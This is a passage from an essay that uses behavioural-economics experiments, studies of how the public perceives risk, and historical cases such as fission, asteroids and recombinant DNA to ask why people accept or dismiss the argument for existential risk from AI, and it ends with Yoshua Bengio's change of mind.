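In the next experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the commission or the ball first. When the choice was free, 55% of ordinary online participants chose to see the commission first, as did 45% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. Some may have had no preference, so the researchers charged five cents, a third of the commission, for one of the options. 41% still chose to see the commission first when that option cost money, while 30% chose to see the ball first when that was the one that cost money.

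The second group seem to have been protecting themselves from temptation. One adviser wanted to learn about the commission later so that she "wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed". Another wanted to know about the commission right away, to be less tempted by the ball. In a later task, advisers could wait to learn their commission until after giving advice. Of those who had preferred to see the ball first, 54.5% chose to wait, compared with 31% of those who had preferred to see the commission first.

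Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested whether selfish people choose to see the commission first and would give selfish advice anyway. They gave advisers the order they wanted 75% of the time, at random, and the opposite order otherwise. Among advisers who got the order they wanted and faced a conflict, those who had wanted to see the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had wanted to see the ball first. Among advisers who got the opposite order, there was no gap. A difference in character alone would have produced a gap in both groups. The link between selfishness and wanting to see the commission first was also weak, although Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call it strong. Advisers who scored one standard deviation higher on a separate measure of selfishness were only about three percentage points more likely to want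 to see the commission first.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain the effect of order with a model of attention. An adviser may fail to register the ball, and if she does register it and finds it unwelcome, she may put it out of her mind. Later she has no evidence in mind and has to judge how likely it is that there was something unwelcome to see. If she is rational, that probability is

(λpφ + (1 − λ)φ) / (λpφ + (1 − λ))

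where λ is the share of balls she registers, p is the share of registered unwelcome ones that she dismisses, and φ is the share that are unwelcome in the first place.

Suppose half of all balls are unwelcome, and she registers 80% of balls but dismisses every unwelcome one she registers. Out of ten balls, she registers four welcome ones, registers and dismisses four unwelcome ones, and misses one of each. She has nothing in mind in six cases, and in five of them the ball was unwelcome. If she knows her own habits, her blank memory should worry her. Suppose instead she registers only 20% of balls. She then has nothing in mind in nine cases out of ten, and in five of those nine the ball was unwelcome, which is hardly more than half. When she misses most things innocently, she can infer very little from a blank memory, and she can recommend the paying product with an easier conscience.

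In the model, ordinary inattention makes it easier to avoid unwelcome evidence. The same could be true of the engineer who is too busy to read Carlsmith's report and her colleague who doesn't want to. If everyone in their office is overworked, he can say he was too busy to read it, and may well believe that himself.

Nobody has yet published an independent test of these results. A registered plan by Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), also called *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, describes a replication with about 300 people in a laboratory in Taiwan, due to finish in February 2027. They point out that in the original game the commission always went to product B when B was the bad version and to product A when B was the good one. This created as many conflicts of interest as possible, but an adviser who knew this could have worked out B's quality from the commission alone. In the new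 version, B's quality and the commission are set at random, independently of each other, and everyone knows the rules. Advisers will also play many rounds and learn how each one turned out. The team expects to detect the effect of order, but has too few participants for a good test of who chooses which order.

### Choosing not to know

Advisers in these experiments eventually had to see the evidence. The best-known experiment on refusing to look at all is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Of the 19 people who faced this choice, 74% took the equal split.

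Another 32 people knew only their own payments, $6 or $5. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as in the first version or swapped, in which case taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. The participants could click a button to find out which, at no cost, but 44% didn't. When the payments were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split. Apparently, many people who would have chosen fairly if they knew that taking $6 would leave the stranger worse off were willing not to find out.

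The groups were tiny, but later work supports the result. The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled similar experiments with 6,531 participants. When people could choose whether to see the free information, about 40% avoided it. People given that choice picked the generous option 15.6 percentage points less often than people who received the information automatically. The other 60% looked, even though looking could only make it harder to keep the extra money with a clear conscience.

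People who chose to look were also more generous than people who received the information without asking for it. This is a selection effect, because those who look tend to be prepared to act on what they find. If the same holds for AI risk, an unusually large share of the people who have read the argument would change their careers or donate money if it convinced them.

In these experiments, people had an incentive not to know something because knowing would oblige them to give something up. Golman and colleagues also review cases in which people avoid information because it would feel bad. For example, investors check their portfolios less often after the stock market has fallen, even though looking doesn't change their losses. Someone with no financial interest in AI could avoid the subject for the same reason. Bengio's reluctance to think about the danger may have had a similar cause.

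### Choosing to believe that a job is safe

A comforting belief can lead to bad decisions later. George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled this trade-off in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). In their model, workers in dangerous jobs can choose how dangerous to believe the jobs are. Believing the truth frightens them. But beliefs persist, so a worker who has convinced herself that she is safe won't buy protective equipment when it becomes available.

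Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A worker has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $8,000. Next year she will be able to buy equipment for $500 that prevents it. Until then she can only worry, and a year of believing the truth is as bad for her as losing $800. If she believed in half the danger, she would suffer half as much. Once the equipment is on sale, she will buy it only if she thinks the chance of an accident is at least 6.25%, since 6.25% of $8,000 is $500. She has three main options:

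| What she believes | Cost of fear this year | Cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, 10% | $800 | $500 for equipment | $1,300 |
| Just enough to buy the equipment, 6.25% | $500 | $500 for equipment | $1,000 |
| No danger | $0 | $800 expected loss from accidents | $800 |

She does best by believing there is no danger and going without the equipment. If fear were half as unpleasant, the middle option would cost $750 and she would choose it. She would still underestimate the danger, but she would protect herself.

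For most people, AI risk resembles a version of this problem in which nobody sells the equipment. A private citizen who wrongly believes that AI is harmless loses almost nothing by her mistake, for the same reason that rational ignorance makes sense for her. Even a slight preference for feeling safe could then settle what she believes. If her friends all expect catastrophe, a slight preference for agreeing with them could have the same effect, and she may also lose little if they are wrong.

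The model's strangest assumption is that the worker knows the truth when she chooses her belief. Kunda would object that the worker also needs reasons for that belief, such as a lack of recent accidents. Some philosophers have argued that people who try to deceive themselves must fail because they know what they are doing. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results count somewhat against this. Advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did, were more likely to recommend the product that paid it than advisers who made the same choice but saw the commission second. But choosing the order of two screens is much easier than choosing to believe that a dangerous factory is safe.

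### Prior beliefs and inattention

Much of what looks like motivated reasoning may come from people's prior beliefs rather than their motives. A student who has always had good marks and then fails an exam may blame the exam. This explanation is flattering, but given her record it is also quite likely to be true, and an observer with no stake in the result might say the same. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s nearly discredited the idea of motivated reasoning by showing that prior beliefs could explain every supposed demonstration of it.

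Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) revived the objection for research on politics in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In a typical study, supporters of two parties judge the same evidence, and each side rates it more highly when it favours their own position. But the two sides also started with different beliefs about the facts, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of evidence that conflicts with everything else you know.

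Suppose two people read a report that concludes AI is dangerous. Both think there is a 50% chance that its author is competent. A competent author would reach this conclusion 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, while an incompetent one would reach it half the time regardless. One reader starts out 80% confident that the danger is real. After reading the report, she should raise her confidence that the author is competent from 50% to 60%. The other reader starts out 2% confident in the danger, and he should lower his confidence in the author's competence to 19%. He will look to her like he is making excuses, although he has followed the rules of probability.

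He should also raise his estimate of the probability that the danger is real, from 2% to about 4.5%. Doubting the author is therefore poor evidence of bias. Better evidence would be if he didn't change his estimate at all, or if he accepted a reassuring report by someone with the same qualifications and an equally surprising conclusion.

The other rival explanation is that people aren't thinking hard enough for their motives to matter. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) showed more than 3,000 Americans true and false news headlines and gave them a short reasoning test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People who did better on the test were also better at telling false headlines from true ones, including headlines that suited their own side. If people used their reasoning to defend their party, the better reasoners should have been especially likely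 to believe false headlines that favoured it. Enke (2024) offers broader support for this explanation in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, arguing that many apparently unrelated mistakes in economic decisions come from the simplifications people use to reduce how much information they have to process.

Laughing at a question about extinction during a press conference looks more like a quick reaction than an attempt to defend something. But people reading headlines in an online survey have little to gain from being wrong. The headline study shows that people can fall for falsehoods without a motive, but it doesn't show how they reason when their income depends on the answer.

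### How experiments can tell the explanations apart

Researchers can rule out prior beliefs as an explanation by assigning the motive at random. Students assigned to represent the motorcyclist had, on average, the same earlier opinions about road accidents as those assigned to represent the driver, so those opinions can't explain why the two sides read the case differently. Surveys that compare people in different jobs can't rule out prior beliefs this way, because people choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe.

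Researchers can also compare people who have similar beliefs but different stakes. In an experiment that Kunda describes, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The women's doubts also disappeared when the article described the health risks as mild. This pattern is hard to explain unless the women who drank a lot of coffee didn't want the article to be true.

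Inattention is harder to rule out. One test is whether people neglect good news as much as bad news, since inattentive people should miss both, while people with a motive should miss mainly the bad news. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked advisers how likely it was that product B was the bad version. Advisers' answers stayed closer to the original 50% when the ball conflicted with the commission than when the two agreed, which suggests a motive. But advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did see it first, also responded less to the ball when it was good news for them. There was only weak evidence that this order increased the bias towards good news. Seeing the commission first may therefore work largely by distracting people from the evidence, so that they follow the commission because they are thinking of nothing else.

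Researchers can test whether people want to avoid information by charging them to stay ignorant, as in the herpes experiment. But people may pay for other reasons. For example, advisers who paid to see their commission first might have been curious about it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia therefore asked about 500 other people to choose the order for an adviser, without seeing the information themselves. These people were more likely to show the adviser the evidence first when their own pay depended on the client getting good advice than when it depended on the adviser recommending the product that paid the commission. Curiosity can't explain that difference, so some of them must have understood that the order would affect the adviser's recommendation.

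A similar experiment could test the claim about AI risk. Researchers could promise half the participants a bonus for writing the best defence of the AI risk argument and the other half a bonus for the best attack on it. Some would learn their side before reading Carlsmith's report and the main replies, and the rest only afterwards. Everyone would then privately estimate the risk as a probability and earn money for predicting what a neutral panel would conclude. If the participants who knew their side in advance ended up further apart than the others, their prior beliefs couldn't explain it. A second experiment could offer people a free summary of the argument, or a small payment for reading it. Anyone who had merely been busy should accept the payment, so people who turned it down would probably have another reason for not wanting to read it.

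### From a 15-cent commission to a career

The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with a salary. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100, which raised the commission to as much as $15, and found no significant change in the effect of order. But only 110 advisers took part at the highest stakes, and about 30% of advisers in these experiments faced no conflict of interest, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate change.

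A larger incentive may not produce more self-deception. When the researchers doubled the ordinary commission to 30 cents, advisers were no keener to see it first. Perhaps people stop feeling torn when enough money is at stake, and simply take it. A highly paid sceptic might therefore need less self-deception than a poorly paid one, if he is content to say things he doesn't believe. On the other hand, few people want to think of their life's work as dangerous, and a five-minute online study doesn't test how people protect a self-image built up over 20 years.

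Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's earlier version of the study, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), reported that 45% of the professionals sampled wanted to see their commission first, though about 62% of the sample had jobs with a duty to act in a client's interest. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research showing that lawyers and law students are prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client.

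Babcock and Loewenstein review a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides commonly cite salaries in similar districts, and each tended to pick districts that helped its own case. Real jobs were at stake, so the result is more relevant to careers than a game with urns. But the study wasn't an experiment, and union leaders may have named convenient districts as a bargaining tactic without believing they were the most similar.

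In the experiments, people were given an incentive before they formed a belief, but in a career the belief can come first. People who already think AI is harmless are more likely to take jobs building it, and people who are already worried are more likely to join safety organisations, so their salaries may have little to do with any later disagreement between them. Once they have started work, however, neither group can read the argument without knowing which answer would suit them, so they can't use the remedy that worked best for the advisers.

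Feedback may or may not correct a bias. A financial adviser who keeps recommending bad products may lose clients, and Lai and colleagues will be able to see whether advisers change as they learn the results of their advice. Someone who overestimates or underestimates existential risk from AI gets no such feedback.

People who know their incentive can still do something about it. Babcock and Loewenstein report that having bargainers list the weaknesses of their own case reduced their bias and the number of failed negotiations. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Expecting to justify a judgement can also backfire, because people who think harder sometimes give weight to irrelevant details. An AI company that wanted an honest internal review of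 the argument could tell the reviewers before they start reading that they will have to defend their conclusions to both Carlsmith and Thorstad.

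## What shapes people's views of unproven technologies?

People judging a technology that hasn't yet harmed anyone have much less to go on than students reading about a road accident, who have testimony to weigh, even if they weigh it badly. In the 2000s, several teams studied how people form views with so little evidence by asking them about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules.

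### Opinions without knowledge

Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein surveyed 706 American adults by telephone in 2004. Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reports that respondents correctly answered an average of four out of six true-or-false questions about nanotechnology, one more than they would expect to get by guessing. Half of them nevertheless supported its use. After controlling for people's backgrounds, Scheufele and Lewenstein found that those who knew more about nanotechnology were no more likely to support it, but those who followed science news were.

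Scheufele thinks it is reasonable to rely on shortcuts like this. Airline passengers can't assess an aircraft, so some choose a large airline or trust the regulator. The political scientist Samuel Popkin calls such behaviour "low-information rationality", and it resembles the rational ignorance that Downs described. But decades of crash records support the passengers' shortcuts, while people judging nanotechnology in 2004 had no such record against which to check their sources.

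In the same survey, 60% agreed that tiny surveillance devices could cost people their privacy, while the most frightening of the four listed risks, the uncontrolled spread of nano-robots, came last. Big Think describes a later survey, also led by Scheufele, in which experts were more concerned than the public about nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment.

In December 2006, Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology. Their paper, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, reports that 81% had heard little or nothing about it. After reading a short description, 89% gave an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. In an earlier poll without a description, about 47% were unsure, so a couple of sentences may have been enough to give many people an opinion. The same could happen when a pollster asks about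 AI and human extinction.

The best predictor of people's opinions was how nanotechnology made them feel, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Adding this answer to a statistical model raised the share of the variation in opinions that the model explained from 18% to 29%. Kahan and colleagues conclude that gut reactions drive these judgements. But someone who has decided that a technology will do more harm than good will naturally say it makes her feel bad, so the correlation can't show whether the feeling or the judgement came first.

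Their example of a snap judgement comes from Berkeley, California, the first government in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city's hazardous waste director hadn't heard of it until the University of California proposed a new laboratory, and he began by asking "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" But the city only required facilities to report how they would handle the particles safely, and asking for information is about the least burdensome step officials can take when they know almost nothing about a possible danger.

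### What two balanced paragraphs did

Kahan's team also ran an experiment within the survey. About 350 participants read two extra paragraphs before giving their opinion. One listed possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and the other listed possible risks, such as particles that could be harmful to breathe in. The remaining 1,500 or so saw only the short description.

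The team had measured everyone's outlook on two scales. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, while communitarians want society to secure its members' basic needs. Hierarchs prefer to distribute resources and duties according to fixed social differences, and egalitarians prefer to ignore those differences. Kahan expected hierarchs and individualists to play down technological risks, because taking such risks seriously would justify restricting business or challenging people in authority. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, give the average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks):

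| Outlook | Description only | With two balanced paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The paragraphs made hierarchical individualists more favourable and both kinds of communitarians less favourable. These shifts cancelled out, so the average hardly changed, but reading the same information slightly increased disagreement.

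Braman and colleagues regard this as strong support for their theory, but the effect was small. A shift of 0.16 is what would happen if about one person in six moved by a single step and everyone else stayed put. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, whom the theory expects to disagree most, both remained above the midpoint of 2.5, so on average both still leaned towards the benefits. Each of the four groups that read the paragraphs probably had only about 100 members, and the team used a lenient statistical test that counted only divergence in the predicted direction. (Differing prior beliefs could also explain such divergence without any motivated reasoning.)

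The survey also casts doubt on the common hope that people will come to agree with experts or enthusiasts as they learn more. Among people who had already heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the first group were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, which reading about nanotechnology can't explain. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan says that people who are enthusiastic about technology learn about it sooner, so pollsters who thought knowledge had produced the favorable views had confused cause with effect. Similarly, Field's correlation between familiarity and worry may arise partly because people inclined to worry are more likely to learn about the subject.

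Kahan's explanation is plausible but uncertain. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a summary by his own team at the Cultural Cognition Project, calls a pro-technology outlook a strong predictor of familiarity with nanotechnology. But in the team's statistical model, individualists were somewhat more likely to have heard of it and hierarchs were less likely, although both outlooks are supposed to make people favour technology. Even with education, sex and race included, the model explained only a small part of the variation in familiarity.

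Reading two paragraphs also doesn't make someone familiar with a subject. Flagg describes focus groups in which Americans read four or five pages about nanotechnology and then discussed it. The share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks rose from 16% to 41%, mostly because fewer people were undecided. Longer reading may therefore move people in the same direction. But Braman and colleagues distrust before-and-after comparisons because participants may want to seem receptive to what they have just read. The reading also covered the role of regulators, which may have reassured participants. A short, fair summary of the AI risk argument probably wouldn't bring people into agreement, but none of these studies tested people who had weighed detailed objections and replies.

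People's views also depend on who delivers the information. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe an experiment in which fictional experts made the arguments. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When they saw experts like themselves on both sides, their views converged. Someone who has heard about AI risk only from people she sees as unlike her may reject it for that reason, and someone else may accept it because she trusts the speaker, in both cases without engaging with the argument.

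John Gastil, a member of Kahan's team, predicted in an announcement by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies that attitudes to nanotechnology might divide along the same lines as attitudes to nuclear power and climate change. Nearly 20 years later, nanotechnology still isn't a major issue in American politics. A small split in a survey experiment probably doesn't become a lasting political divide unless politicians or campaigners take up the issue.

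### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike what others want to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea mainly on environmental problems. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which people read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When the remedy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not differ by remedy.

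Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime. In another experiment, participants read about either looser or tighter gun laws as a remedy for violent break-ins, then judged how common such break-ins were. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the remedy was looser laws.

How people deal with warming can affect how much the planet warms, but it can't explain a 33-percentage-point gap in whether people believe a forecast. Still, the Republicans may have been judging the writer. A text that recommends free-market solutions sounds as if it comes from someone who shares their values, and Kahan's experiments with fictional experts suggest that this alone makes a claim more believable. Each experiment also had only 120 to 188 people, so probably only a few dozen Republicans read each version, and the true gap could easily be much smaller than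 33 points.

Nobody seems to have published a test of solution aversion for existential risk from AI. A proposed remedy could plausibly push people in either direction. An engineer who expects a pause to end her project has a reason to doubt the danger, while someone who has always wanted to rein in technology companies has a reason to believe in it. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same summary of the AI risk argument, then tell some participants that the remedy is a government-imposed pause and others that it is a prize fund for technical research. Attributing the remedy to a different author would make participants less likely to treat it as a clue about whoever wrote the summary. The researchers would then ask participants for the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything, because a better remedy would reasonably lower the overall risk.

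It is hard to guess which political party would show more of this effect. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes AI as an issue that is not polarised, despite some partisan differences, much as its researchers found in 2022. There is some evidence that American conservatives are less comfortable with AI than liberals because they consider it riskier. But conservatives saw more benefit in nanotechnology than liberals did, at least among the people who read Kahan's two paragraphs, averaging 2.71 compared with 2.62 for liberals.

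Views on how AI will affect jobs may be dividing faster. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, who found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. They think politicians could easily exploit this.

More general attitudes also matter. In Kahan's survey, people who worried about nuclear power and global warming also tended to be wary of nanotechnology. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns about AI were related to whether they had used a chatbot, how much they trusted science, and whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Most people will have a view about precaution long before they hear any argument about AI. But the study's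 findings are about concern over AI in general, and may not carry over to the argument for existential risk.

### Whether worries compete

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The complaint is more plausible if people have what psychologists call a finite pool of worry, so that when concern about one danger rises, concern about others falls.

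Recent tests have been mixed, partly because worry and attention don't behave in the same way. The economists Matthew Kotchen and Matthew Kahn found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change, but that people who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about climate change.

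Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea for AI in three experiments with 10,800 people (1,500 British, the rest American). Participants saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These people had read only headlines, not a detailed argument, so even brief exposure can increase alarm without study.

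The experiments gave little evidence that this comes at the expense of concern about immediate harms. In the first, the same headlines slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

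*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on these results, concludes that the claim about distraction is simply untrue. That goes too far, because the experiments measured only what people thought. People can easily worry about two risks at once, but critics also fear that existential risk will take up journalists' space and legislators' time, which are limited. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accepts that resources are limited, but argues that this is a reason to work on both kinds of risk together, since rules for AI have to deal with both.

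Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But when asked how significant the impact would be if each occurred, they gave similar ratings to existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Anyone who had really imagined human extinction would surely have rated it far worse than biased software. Many participants may not have pictured it at all, or the ten-point scale may have left too little room to show the difference.

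Campaigns also seem to work better when they focus on immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raised concern more than those about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for persuasive messages. A message about jobs could win support for regulating AI without leading anyone to examine the argument for existential risk.

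### Nuclear fission

Surveys can't show whether people were right to worry or not to worry. For some older technologies, the answer is now known.

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was irritated when experts called something impossible, read a report of the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he realised how atoms might yield power. If an atom released two neutrons whenever one hit it, those two could hit two more atoms, and the reaction would multiply.

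Rutherford knew the subject well. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms the year before, and he knew that very few of the particles they fired hit a nucleus, so the process used far more energy than it released. That was true of every method then known. He seems to have been less dismissive in private, and advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, to keep an eye on the subject.

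Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as he imagined, and he spent five years looking for one. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to tell the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium.

In early 1939, Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi were both in New York and had much the same evidence. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results from Nazi Germany. Fermi thought this was absurd, because he considered a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi this meant playing down the possibility,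 and for Szilard it meant assuming that the danger was real and taking precautions. By March, both had detected the extra neutrons a chain reaction would need. A French team published its own measurements in April, and within a few years several governments were working on a bomb.

This history doesn't fit the claim that people dismiss dangers because they have no incentive to study them. Rutherford knew the field better than almost anyone, but nobody had yet thought of the crucial argument. Fermi knew the argument, and his 10% was twice the median probability that AI researchers now give for human extinction or something similar. He and Szilard disagreed about how to act on a 10% chance, though they had similar reasons to fear Hitler. Szilard was a Jewish refugee from Germany, and Fermi had left Fascist Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife.

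Price sides with Rabi. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, so dismissing existential risk from AI requires an exceptionally strong case. He suggests a rough upper limit on acceptable risk of about one in 10 million, the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Ng's illustrative estimate produced the same figure.

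The principle is sound, but the limit is hard to apply. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so one accident in 10 million flights still means three or four accidents a year. Price doesn't say whether his limit covers one AI system, one year or the whole future, which greatly affects how strict it is. A strict limit also helps little if the risk estimates are unreliable. Price recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers at the agency told the physicist Richard Feynman that the actual risk was closer to 1 in 100.

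### Asteroid impacts

In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers who wanted to look for the next one still faced what they called the "giggle factor". In 1992, a NASA working group proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of telescopes to search for large asteroids, but the agency did not build it.

Two years later, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. In 1998, NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It reached that target by 2011, and none of the asteroids it had found was likely to hit the Earth in the next century. By about 2020, its annual planetary defence budget had passed $100 million. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

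Asteroids of this size hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Governments paid for a search even though that chance is far lower than the probability most AI researchers give for an AI catastrophe. Some of the people raising the alarm had something to gain, since astronomers wanted telescopes and, after the Cold War, some weapons designers wanted to use nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. These motives gave sceptics a reason to check the calculations, which held up.

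However, the danger from asteroids was easier to accept than the danger from AI. Craters show how often asteroids have hit the Earth, and in 1994 anyone could see pictures of a comet hitting Jupiter. The remedy was cheap and threatened no industry, so there was little reason for solution aversion. The search also showed that the largest asteroids were less of an immediate threat than anyone could have known beforehand, a result welcome to both sceptics and people who were worried. No comparable survey could show which AI systems are safe.

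### Recombinant DNA

Both of those dangers were real, so looking only at them would make ridicule seem more foolish than it usually is. Leading experts took seriously the danger of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but the disaster they feared never happened.

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and other scientists warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Some of the public remained worried, and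 in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments there for several months.

No epidemic followed. As scientists learned more about the risks, the US government relaxed its rules, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria. Precautions may have prevented some accidents, but they can't fully explain why there was no disaster, because scientists later did vast numbers of these experiments under much looser rules. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

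Berg and his colleagues had studied the danger more closely than almost anyone, and they had an incentive to play it down because the pause stopped their own experiments. By the earlier reasoning about testimony and motives, their alarm deserved a lot of weight, but it turned out to be excessive. Even so, taking it seriously wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the voluntary pause lasted only about seven months and gave scientists time to work out which experiments could safely go ahead.

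## Which incentives act on people who judge AI risk?

Berg and his colleagues paused some of their experiments for a few months. An AI researcher who accepts the AI risk argument may have to ask whether decades of their own work have made the world more dangerous. Yoshua Bengio faced that question in 2023 and wrote about it candidly.

### Bengio's change of mind

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio looked back on a research career that began in 1986. For most of it he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control, because the systems in his laboratory were far from human abilities. Then he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about AI systems with the wrong goals. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments,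 such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He was glad that others studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without a fundamental design change. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

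Much of this is ordinary updating on new evidence. Suppose that in 2019 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. He would then have put the risk over those 20 years at 1%. If he now puts the chance of arrival at 90%, his estimate of the risk rises to 9%, even though his opinion of Russell's argument hasn't changed. Someone who thinks a danger is probably a century away can reasonably leave it to others for now.

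Evidence alone doesn't explain the rest as well. Bengio writes that accepting the argument meant questioning the value of his own work. People want to see themselves as good, he says, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life, then hearing you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. The wish to see his work as good could explain why a book he understood had so little effect on him. His search for ChatGPT's failures also fits a wish for reassurance, although a careful scientist with nothing at stake would have done the same.

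Money seems to have played little part, since TIME reports that the higher salaries in industry never tempted Bengio. He had looked into the risk and then had a reason not to dwell on what he found, so he is a poor example of someone who dismissed it because he had no incentive to look.

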